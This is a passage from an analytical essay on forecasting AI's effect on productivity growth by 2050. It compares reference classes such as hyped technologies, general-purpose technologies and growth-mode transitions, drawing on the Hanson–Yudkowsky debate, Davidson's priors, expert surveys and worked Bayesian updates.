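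Physical limits are another objection to growth on this scale, and Hanson largely accepts it. He points out that even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years could complete 20 doublings, more than any earlier mode, in 40 years. Limits would then probably stop growth within a few decades at most. But very fast growth could still have a large effect by 2050, even if it can't last long. If output grows by 5% a year from 2027 to 2050, it roughly triples, and it is hard to think of a physical limit that would prevent this.

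Other researchers who expect very fast growth also use thresholds well below Hanson's. Davidson applies his 30% threshold for "explosive" growth to gross world product. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also requires output to be at least 30% above its previous annual peak, so that a recovery from a crash doesn't count. It gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century, not by 2050, and warns that the forecast extends economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

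Growth of 30% a year is only about six times the rate in Hanson's 15-year doubling, so reaching it would take a much smaller jump than the one to farming or to industry. A forecaster who accepts that a transition multiplies the growth rate, and that the change takes a decade or two, should expect a large effect if AI starts one soon.

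## Arguments for preferring one class to another

The three counts lead to incompatible forecasts, ranging from a small effect if hyped technologies are the right reference class to a possibly large one if growth-mode transitions are. Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about how to choose a reference class in 2008, and other bloggers soon joined in.

### Reference class tennis

In a 2008 post, Hanson put the next great change in the same class as animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought faster growth. He expected readers to object that this time would be an exception, and compared them to people who had believed the old rules no longer applied to internet companies.

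The blogger taw used the same method to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw put belief in a technological singularity, a leap in machine intelligence that transforms the world, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw said that such beliefs are numerous and none has ever come true, and concluded that a singularity is very unlikely.

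Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class "beliefs the future will be just like the past", and gave that class a success rate of zero too. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and explained his objection to it in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the change from evolution to human design. He concluded from those two cases that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to claim afterwards that AI resembled their class all along, but this doesn't help a forecaster choose a class now.

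taw's class is easy to criticise. It mixes religious prophecy with forecasts about machines, and the record is 0% only if we leave out everyone who correctly expected steam or electricity to change the world. Even a perfect record of failure doesn't imply a chance of zero. By Laplace's rule, 100 failures in 100 cases imply a chance of about 1%. In a reply to a commenter, taw accepted a version of this point, granting that anyone with a tiny reference class has to give extreme events a high probability. The class of hyped technologies is a more defensible version of taw's comparison, because all its members are at least technologies.

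One commenter on taw's post argued that reference classes work because things that share visible features usually share hidden ones too, and the hidden ones determine what happens to them. A student's earlier essays are a good guide to the next one because the same habits produced all of them. Yudkowsky accepts the method in cases like this, where the new case is as similar to the past ones as they are to each other. He objects when people cite experiments on homework and Christmas shopping as proof that the outside view also works for the future of civilisation.

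Growth-mode transitions meet Yudkowsky's standard for a reference class better than he suggests. The evolution of brains and the invention of farming differ so much from each other that AI could hardly differ more from either. But a class whose members vary that much can support only a very wide forecast.

### Causes and abstractions

Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, accepting that this gives only vague predictions. His main example, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, simply extrapolating the trend would ignore the change in its cause. Yudkowsky thought progress ought to speed up in that case, though he wouldn't guess by how much.

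Another of his examples is the hemlock that killed Socrates. We can predict Socrates's death from the deaths of other people who drank hemlock, or from chemistry, because hemlock contains a poison that stops nerves from controlling muscles. A chemist could make the second prediction without knowing of any poisoning.

Hanson did not accept that he was using superficial analogies while Yudkowsky studied deep causes. He argued that everyone who thinks about something new uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. A hammer's length and conductivity matter when we decide whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, and its weight and volume matter when we decide whether to carry it in a tool kit, but neither description is deeper. For AI, Hanson wanted to know which abstractions had proved reliable elsewhere. His own came from the study of economic growth, where thousands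 of researchers had tried them on other cases for decades. Yudkowsky had worked out most of his for himself, and few other people had used them. *Test Near, Apply Far* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises Hanson's rule that we should check that an abstraction is useful for familiar things before applying it to remote ones.

Yudkowsky answered that the decision to group farming, industry and AI together already depends on a theory of what matters about them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. The history of economic eras is the wrong guide to the chance that a single bomb could cause human extinction, but we know this only because we have thought about how bombs work.

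Both men seem to be right. A forecaster can't choose a class without some view about causes, and an untested view deserves limited trust. They also agreed about more than the argument suggests. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and Hanson put the chance that his own series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

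Hanson has used all three classes. He compares a future economy run by machine intelligence with farming and industry, and today's AI with general-purpose technologies. According to AI Impacts, he also thinks the current AI boom looks like the earlier ones from an outside view. These positions are compatible because the first concerns what machines might eventually do, the second what present software does, and the third how people behave when they get excited about AI. The choice of class for a forecast up to 2050 therefore depends partly on which kind of AI will exist by then.

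### The philosophers' proposals

Philosophers have looked for a general rule for choosing between reference classes. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) illustrates the difficulty using the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so the two classes lead to opposite predictions about whether he was a pacifist.

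Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. To estimate how long a fifty-year-old with tuberculosis will live, we would use statistics on fifty-year-olds with tuberculosis rather than on everyone aged fifty. This rule works when one class lies inside the other. When the classes only overlap, as Nixon's do, Reichenbach held that we can infer nothing until we have statistics on the cases that belong to both.

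The classes for AI overlap. Railways, electricity, computers and the internet were all both hyped and general-purpose, and their measured contributions range from about 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year. This favours a moderate effect, but the group is too small to give reliable statistics and is relevant only if AI becomes general-purpose. Steam, the only technology in all three classes, had a moderate effect, but a single case is not enough to generalise from.

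Wesley Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class, because it has the most cases. A class is homogeneous if no known feature divides it into groups with different frequencies of the outcome. The class of hyped technologies is not homogeneous, because three of the four in the earlier table that involved national-scale construction became general-purpose, compared with one of the other six.

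General-purpose technologies pass the same test too easily. None of them had a large effect, so the frequency of large effects is zero however we divide them. Salmon's rule can detect the influence of a feature only if some past cases had it and others didn't. No past general-purpose technology could replace human labour in general, the feature people most often cite when they call AI different, so the rule can't show whether that feature matters.

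The legal scholar Edward Cheng studied the problem in court cases, where lawyers use statistics to value damaged property or predict whether an offender will reoffend, and each side can pick the class that suits it. His solution, previewed in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) and set out in full in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), is to choose a class the way statisticians choose a model. A class that is too broad ignores differences that matter, while one that is too narrow reflects chance features of a few cases.

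One common measure of this trade-off is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed record under the fitted model. A lower score is better. For the ten hyped technologies, a single success rate of 40% scores 15.5. Separate rates for national construction projects (three of four succeeded) and for everything else (one of six) score 13.9, so the narrower class looks better.

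That result depends on a single judgement, whether to count supersonic airliners as a national project. Someone reasonably could, because governments also paid for them before the returns were clear. The rates then become three in five and one in five, the score rises to 15.7, and the single class is slightly better. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* explains that such criteria can't correct for over-fitting when researchers design a model after seeing the data, or try too many models without good reason. This is a concern for AI because anyone who draws up a class today already knows how railways and Concorde turned out.

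Cheng's method is still useful for checking whether to split a class. It doesn't work for choosing among the three classes for AI, because its scores are comparable only between models of the same data, and a list of inventions and a series of world output are different data.

Hájek argues that every account of probability meets the reference class problem, and he suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. AI can then have one probability of a large effect given that it is a hyped technology and another given that it is general-purpose. Both can be correct, just as a flight can have one crash risk given its airline and another given the make of the plane. The forecaster still has to decide which probability to act on. Ideally it would be the probability given everything known about AI, but no historical count supplies that.

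### Five tests of fit

None of these rules determines which class is best, but together with the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, they suggest questions to ask about any proposed class. Could we tell that AI belongs in the class before knowing the outcome? Does the class have enough members? Does AI share the features that caused its members' outcomes? Would the estimate stay about the same if the definition changed slightly? Has anyone used the class to forecast well before?

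| Test | Hyped technologies | General-purpose technologies | Growth-mode transitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership settled in advance | Good: investment and public statements show the hype | Fair: improvement is visible early, but wide use comes late | Bad: faster growth is part of the definition |
| Number of cases | Fair: ten familiar ones, and many that people have forgotten | Fair: ten since 1750, but only three with measured effects | Bad: two economic transitions |
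| Shared causes | Weak: hype attracts money but doesn't make a technology useful | Good if AI mainly assists people | Good only if AI can replace people in general |
| Stability when redrawn | Bad: the success rate runs from 10% to 75% | Good for large effects, which no list contains; fair for the line between small and moderate | Bad: the chance by 2050 runs from 0.5% to one in three |
| Past success in forecasting | Hardly tested | One notable success | Missed the growth of 2000 to 2019 |

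The success in the last row is Paul David's. In 1990, when computers seemed to be doing little for productivity, he pointed out that factories had also taken decades to benefit from electric motors. American productivity growth picked up about five years later. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people remember the comparison largely because it turned out to be right.

Hanson's growth modes have a worse track record, and nobody seems to have tallied the outcomes of hyped technologies. Dismissing all of them would have been right for supersonic travel but wrong for the internet.

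The tests shouldn't count equally, because if a class fails the test of shared causes, its other scores hardly matter. A class can have many members and a steady record and still mislead us about a case that works differently. General-purpose technologies have the highest total score, but the main argument for using growth-mode transitions, despite their bad scores on nearly every other test, is that AI might be able to do something that electricity and computers could not.

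### Whether AI can replace people in general

Suppose AI takes over some of the work that people now do, at negligible cost. To add 3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, it has to raise output per hour by about a third, so that the same output needs about a quarter fewer hours of human work. This holds whether the people it frees find other jobs or stop working, though if they find other jobs, firms would also need to invest in equipment for them. Freeing about a quarter of all working hours within a decade is much less than full automation, but far more than any earlier general-purpose technology did so quickly.

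Growth could remain fast for much longer if machines did nearly all the work, including the work of building more machines. Ignoring shortages of land, energy and materials, the economy would then grow each year by roughly

share of output reinvested × (a machine's yearly output / its cost) − share of machines that wear out.

A hypothetical economy reinvests a quarter of its output each year, and a fifth of its machines wear out. If a machine costs as much as it produces in a year, the economy grows by 5% a year. If machines cost half as much, it grows by 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The price of machine labour therefore matters as much as what machines can do, which supports Baily and colleagues' objection about cost.

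Replacing researchers would have a further effect, because new technology could then help to produce the next improvement without waiting for people. In a simplified version of the models that growth economists use,

growth of technology = *c* × *R* / *A*^*b*

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, *c* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as technology advances. If machines do the research and their effort rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *c* × *A*^(1 − *b*). Growth then accelerates if *b* is below 1 and slows down if it is above. Building more machines as the economy grows would make acceleration easier. Yudkowsky claimed something similar in the debate with Hanson, that an AI improving itself would either get almost nowhere or take off, depending on whether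 the feedback exceeded a threshold.

Hanson tested this idea against the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. The tools were far ahead of their time, but they never made the team radically productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that a small group, or a single AI, is unlikely to supply them all.

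Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's computer mouse with a self-improving AI. Better tools did not make Engelbart's people think faster, so the case tells us little about a process without people in it. It does suggest that the many small steps in research can limit its overall speed. If AI can do nine tenths of them and people must do the rest, the slowest human step may still set the pace. Drug trials and building new factories also take time, however quickly anyone thinks.

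These arguments about machines and research don't use a base rate. The number of past transitions matters only if those transitions had something in common with AI. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives one reason to think they did. Farming tied people to one place and led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and so to writing. Its surpluses also supported cities. On this account, farming mattered largely because it changed how people accumulated ideas, and an AI that did research would change that too. If farming mattered mainly because it provided more food, it resembles AI much less.

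Karnofsky's forecast depends heavily on evidence of this kind. His *Forecasting transformative AI* cites Davidson's estimate of a 13% chance of transformative AI by 2060, which is based on only three facts: how long people have tried to build it, how much they have invested, and that they haven't yet succeeded. Karnofsky's own estimate is about 50%, so most of his confidence must come from other evidence. Someone who rejects that evidence has no reason, based on the three facts alone, to go much above 13%.

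### How far to trust causal forecasts

Detailed stories about how a technology will develop have often been wrong, and Yudkowsky's own record is a common example. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews his old papers and mailing-list posts and finds dramatic, confident beliefs about technology. The older ones proved wrong, and those not yet settled look overconfident. Herbert Simon also reasoned from how machines work when he wrongly predicted in 1965 that they would match human workers within twenty years.

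*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a blogger's review, compares the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 with what happened over the following decade or so, and judges Hanson slightly more accurate. Yudkowsky saw that the AI systems of the day had almost nothing in common and argued that an improvement to one would help the others little. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and later converge, as cars did after the age of steam. AI systems have since converged on neural networks, mostly of a single design, and improvements spread easily among them, so on this point Hanson's reference class gave the better forecast.

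Yudkowsky also believed that clever algorithms would matter much more than computing power, and thought a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind as capable as a human one. Most AI progress since 2012 has depended on vast increases in computing power. This mistake weakens his case for sudden progress, because an AI that needs new data centres to improve can't take off overnight, but it doesn't show that AI can't replace human workers.

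But Hanson was wrong to see promise in Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts by hand. He also expected software copies of scanned human brains to arrive before other machine intelligence, partly because he had extrapolated trends in the technology they would need. Yudkowsky was right on both points. Hanson's narrow win in the review is weak evidence about either method, because the review covers two people and a few predictions, which its author had to extract from 700 pages of argument. Yudkowsky struggled to think of a historical case in which a trend and a causal argument had clearly conflicted.

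Even a proper comparison would need a clearer definition of the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in the blog post *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term had once meant forecasting from a reference class but had come to cover many other methods, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, or distrusting a conclusion because it sounds strange. He recommended naming the particular method, since evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

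His advice helps with the dispute over AI. Flyvbjerg's roads and tramways are evidence for comparing a project with many similar finished ones. They give little support to Hanson's doubling times, which come from fitting curves to ancient population estimates, or to taw's 0%, much of whose appeal comes from the strangeness of the prediction.

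## Combining the classes into one forecast

A forecaster who sees some merit in all three classes can take a forecast from each and combine them, giving more weight to the classes that seem more relevant. The most thorough example in AI forecasting is Davidson's 2021 report, the source of the 1-in-130 bound. It forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at virtually any cognitive task.

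### Davidson's procedure

Davidson considers someone who has been in isolation since AI research began in 1956 and has heard only how much effort researchers are making and that they haven't yet built AGI. The chance this person should give to AGI in the coming years depends mainly on how likely success was in the first year of research. To estimate that, Davidson lists reference classes for AGI, works out the yearly chance of success each one suggests, and weights the results by relevance.

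| Reference class | Yearly chance of success | Davidson's view of the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | most informative |
| Technological developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100, or on a stricter reading 1 in 300 | weakly informative |
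| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The cautious estimate of 1 in 300 allows for failed projects missing from that list. He uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 to guard against absurdly high estimates. He supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies that year. If each had a high yearly chance of success, the world would get several of them every decade. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would presumably have lowered the estimate.

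Davidson combined the four classes by judgment rather than with a formula, which he did not find useful. He thought the yearly chance was probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

The next step is to allow for the years of failure. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *k* years is

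*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule is the special case *N* = 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. But Laplace's rule assumes even odds of success in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years.

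Counting years ignores how fast the effort is growing. Davidson repeats the calculation twice, first counting each 1% increase in total research time as one attempt, then counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both have grown quickly, so many more attempts fit into the years to 2036, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15%. He then averages the three rules, with a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible, and gets 8%. The result ranges from 1% with pessimistic choices throughout to 18% with optimistic ones.

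### Reweighting rules by their past predictions

Davidson does not keep the weights in this average fixed. A rule by which AGI should already have arrived made a bad prediction, so it loses weight to rules that made better ones. Each rule's new weight is proportional to

old weight × probability the rule gave to what actually happened.

The table applies this to three rules that count calendar years and start with equal weights.

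| Chance of AGI in the first year | Starting weight | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With equal weights, the average chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%. Reweighting lowers it to 5.4%, mostly because the first rule loses nearly all its weight.

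The other two rules are much harder to tell apart. If a forecaster starts with only those two, at 50% each, 64 years without AGI shift the weights only to 39% and 61%, because that outcome was likely under both rules. The three classes for AI have the same problem, since they all fit the productivity data so far. Their weights can change much only with evidence that is much more likely under one class than another.

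### From arrival to impact

Davidson's 8% is the chance that AGI will exist by 2036, not a forecast of its effect on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of experts whose median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper attributes the gap to the time economic deployment takes, although the wording of the two questions may explain part of it.

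Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate of its probability by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then, but other forecasts have moved toward earlier dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power now centre on the 2030s, and the survey's date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than that of a survey one year before.

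The forecasts diverge because Davidson's isolated person never sees what AI systems can do. Epoch AI listed this as a weakness in 2022, when leaving out that evidence seemed to make the near-term forecasts too high, because AI was still far from AGI. After four more years of progress, leaving it out more likely makes them too low.

An arrival forecast can still contribute to a forecast of economic effects. Epoch AI puts the chance that AGI arrives before 2050 at about 11%, on Davidson's central assumptions. If AGI that arrives by then has a 50% chance of adding more than 3 percentage points to average annual productivity growth over some decade ending by 2050, the chance of a large effect by this route is 5 or 6%. The 50% is probably too high, because AGI that arrived in 2045 would have only five years to raise the average for a decade.

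### A weighted forecast of the effect

The same kind of average works directly on the three classes for AI. If *w* is a class's weight and *p* is the chance of a large effect when that class is the right guide, then

chance of a large effect = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃.

All the figures in the next table are illustrative, though the earlier counts suggest their rough size.

| | Small effect | Moderate effect | Large effect |
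| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If hyped technologies are the right guide | 85% | 14.9% | 0.1% |
| If general-purpose technologies are | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| If growth-mode transitions are | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Average with weights of 30, 60 and 10% | 43.7% | 46.7% | 9.6% |
| Average with weights of 30, 69 and 1% | 46.2% | 52.2% | 1.6% |

The only difference between the two averages is that nine percentage points of weight have moved from growth-mode transitions to general-purpose technologies. This hardly affects the relative chances of a small and a moderate effect, but it cuts the chance of a large one to a sixth of what it was. With these figures, the chance of a large effect is always about nine tenths of the weight on transitions, plus a little over half a percentage point. Two people who disagree about whether AI will transform the economy will therefore disagree about that chance by nearly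 as much as they disagreed about the weight. Calculating the average shows them the source of their disagreement but doesn't give either of them a reason to change their mind.

Timing can distort the result. A forecaster might give transitions a weight of 40% because they think AI will probably transform the economy eventually. But if half of that 40% is for transitions after 2050, the 90% in the table is far too high. The forecaster must either use the chance of a transition that starts early enough to count as the weight, or lower the 90%.

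The 1% for general-purpose technologies is also open to dispute. None of ten such technologies since 1750 had a large effect, and from that record Laplace's rule gave about 8%. Using 8% raises the two averages to 13.8% and 6.4%, and general-purpose technologies then account for most of the 6.4%.

Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule applies here too, because the rule assumes even odds that the first of these technologies would have a large effect. Someone who started at 1 in 90 would be at 1 in 100 after ten cases without a large effect. So the 1% is almost entirely a starting assumption, and ten cases are too few to test it.

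### Multiplying nested shares

A forecaster can avoid weighting the classes by treating them as stages. Some hyped technologies become general-purpose, and some general-purpose technologies bring about a growth-mode transition. Multiplying the two shares gives the chance that a hyped technology does both.

Four of the ten hyped technologies counted earlier became general-purpose. Of the 24 general-purpose technologies that Lipsey and his co-authors name, two have a good claim to have started a transition, the domestication of plants and the steam engine. The result is

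4/10 × 2/24 ≈ 3.3%.

With a first share of 10%, the low end of the earlier estimate, it falls to 0.8%.

This method lets the forecast reflect what we already know about AI. If the evidence that AI is general-purpose is convincing, AI has passed the first stage, so the 40% for that stage no longer applies and the forecast rises to 2 in 24, or about 8%.

But the two shares come from different populations. The hyped technologies all date from the last two centuries, whereas the list of 24 goes back to the start of farming. None of the four hyped technologies that became general-purpose clearly started a transition by itself, so a share calculated from the hyped technologies alone would be zero in four.

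The second share also depends on what we count as a cause. It doubles to 4 in 24 if we include the domestication of animals and the factory system. Neither share accounts for timing, so their product is the chance that the transition ever happens, not the chance of a large effect by 2050.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of reference classes, Freitas-Groff directly estimates what share of major inventions, or of inventions that looked potentially transformative at the time, turned out to be transformative. The estimates run from about 1% to 18%, depending on the definitions. He calls the definitions subjective, and the range is wide enough to include almost every figure above.

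### Two ways to average probabilities

Someone with no opinion about the weights might average the three chances of a large effect, 0.1%, 1% and 90%. The arithmetic mean is 30%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root. Converting the result back into a probability gives about 4%.

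The arithmetic mean is correct when each probability is conditional on a different hypothesis, exactly one hypothesis is true, and each hypothesis is weighted by its probability. Class weights fit this description, so the arithmetic mean is the right average here. But the 30% figure depends on giving growth-mode transitions a one-in-three chance of being the right guide, well above the 10 to 20% that the historical counts suggested for a transition from any cause by 2050.

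The geometric mean of odds is better suited to combining the opinions of several people who have each considered all the evidence. If they learn something that doubles each person's odds, the geometric mean also doubles, so the result is the same whether they combine their forecasts before or after updating. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property.

For reference classes, however, the geometric mean is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. Counting past technologies could not show whether the chance based on hyped technologies is one in a thousand or one in a million, but moving from the first to the second would cut the geometric mean from about 4% to under 0.5%. The arithmetic mean would barely change.

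Freitas-Groff reports both means, which shows how much the choice can matter. His main subject is the risk that AI more intelligent than people causes human extinction. He collects several estimates for each reference class, and the table gives their averages for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species driven extinct by a much more capable new species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
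| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other feared causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Across all of Freitas-Groff's classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, less than a hundredth as large. He had to replace estimates of zero with the next lowest figure to calculate the geometric mean, since a single zero would make the result zero.

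The estimates also vary widely within a class. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk from a more capable newcomer. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight species gives 6%, and averaging over all 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. He includes all three estimates and weights them by judgement.

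He weights estimates equally by default, but gives less weight to those that largely repeat one another and more to classes with a strong intuitive case. Giving less weight to repeated estimates would matter for the economic forecast too, because the records of hyped technologies and general-purpose technologies overlap.

### Surveys and published scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and forecast the American economy under each scenario, which is the information needed to calculate a weighted forecast.

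| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review or do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most tasks. The probabilities of these scenarios are about what AI will be able to do, so they are not weights for the reference classes. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think electricity is the right comparison for AI's economic effects.

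Many economists seem to think this. Their median growth forecast in the rapid scenario was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1.0 to 7.0%. Karger and colleagues report that economists justified their modest forecasts partly by citing electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some also noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Because some respondents used general-purpose technologies as a reference class to make their forecasts, the survey is not independent support for choosing that class.

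We can roughly estimate the chance of a large effect from the economists' answers. A large effect would require AI to raise growth from the 1.7% of typical long-run projections to more than 4.7%. If we fit a normal curve to the economists' median and the top of their 80% range for the rapid scenario, about a third of the probability lies above 4.7%. Multiplying that by the scenario's 14% probability gives about 5%, between the two weighted averages of 9.6% and 1.6%. The other two scenarios would add to this.

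The AI experts' higher forecast for GDP growth implied a large effect, but their median forecast for total factor productivity growth in the same scenario was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. That is about 1.4 points above the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 1.1% for the late 2040s. Converting to output per hour raises the difference to only about 2 points, a moderate effect.

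Karger and colleagues also found in their survey that long-run forecasts differed mainly because people disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. If the survey finding is right, better predictions of AI's abilities would not settle most of the dispute over reference classes.

The sample is a reason for caution. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers corrected for these differences, but no correction can rule out that people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI hold unusual views about it.

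The fund manager Vanguard publishes scenario weights that correspond more closely to the reference classes. In an interview with ETFdb (2024), Khang of Vanguard put the chance of the optimistic scenario at 45 to 50% at one point and 45 to 55% at another. In this scenario, AI becomes a general-purpose technology, like electricity in the 1920s. The status quo gets 10 to 20%. That leaves roughly 25 to 45% for the pessimistic scenario, in which AI disappoints and, according to Vanguard, the American economy grows by less than 1.8% a year.

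The optimistic scenario resembles general-purpose technologies, and the pessimistic one resembles the failures among hyped technologies. No scenario resembles a growth-mode transition, possibly because Vanguard's model covers only the last 130 years, all within the industrial era. An investor who used these weights to estimate the chance of a large effect would get a figure close to zero, mainly because none of the scenarios includes one.

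### One number or a range

Vanguard's weights also show how a single average can mislead. The status quo lies between the other two scenarios, so the average growth rate would probably be close to it, even though Vanguard considers it the least likely of the three. Reporting the chances of a small, moderate and large effect separately avoids this.

A forecast can give the chance of a large effect as a range. With the illustrative figures above, varying the weight on transitions from 1 to 20%, and adjusting the weight on general-purpose technologies to compensate, gives a range of about 2 to 19%. Readers can see from this range, much better than from the single figure of 9.6%, how much the answer depends on judgement. Davidson's range of 1 to 18% for AGI by 2036 also shows this, although he calls both ends quite extreme because each combines several choices that push the estimate in the same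 direction.

A range is less useful than a single probability to someone who has to act. An insurer can't charge a premium of between 2 and 19%, and nobody can score a range as precisely afterwards. If a forecaster thinks weights of 1% and 10% on transitions are equally plausible, the consistent probability to bet on is halfway between the two results, or 5.6%. The range is still worth stating beside it, because a forecaster at 5.6% who is unsure of the weights should change their mind much faster on new evidence than one who is confident in them.

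Freitas-Groff also sees ranges as useful even when people can't agree on a class, because the spread of results shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low forecast. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about reference class tennis. In the illustrative table, the chance of a large effect exceeds 1% only if the forecaster gives some weight to growth-mode transitions.

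## Updating the weights on evidence about AI

The illustrative chance of a large effect was 9.6%, using weights of 30% on hyped technologies, 60% on general-purpose technologies and 10% on growth-mode transitions. New evidence about AI should change those weights by Davidson's rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability of that evidence under the corresponding reference class.

### A worked update

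Suppose something happens that had a 5% probability if hyped technologies are the right reference class, 15% if general-purpose technologies are, and 30% if growth-mode transitions are. These figures are illustrative too.

| Class | Weight before | Probability of the observation | Product | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyped technologies | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 11% |
| General-purpose technologies | 60% | 15% | 9% | 67% |
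| Growth-mode transitions | 10% | 30% | 3% | 22% |

The products add up to 13.5%, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. The chance of a large effect rises from 9.6% to about 21%. The chance of a small effect falls from 44% to 30%, and the chance of a moderate one hardly changes.

The observation was improbable under every class, but this makes no difference. Probabilities of 10, 30 and 60% would have led to the same weights, because only the likelihood ratios matter. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one class than under another:

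new odds between two classes = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The observation is twice as probable under transitions as under general-purpose technologies, so the odds of transitions against general-purpose technologies rise from 1:6 to 1:3.

Evidence that only rules out hype changes the forecast much less. Suppose an observation is impossible if hyped technologies are the right guide and equally probable under the other two classes. The weight on hype drops to zero, but the chance of a large effect rises only to about 14%. To raise that chance much further, a forecaster needs evidence that is more probable under transitions than under general-purpose technologies.

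### Revenue and adoption

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. Revenue is better evidence than share prices because customers are paying for something they can use. But most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which still fund most of their spending with investors' money.

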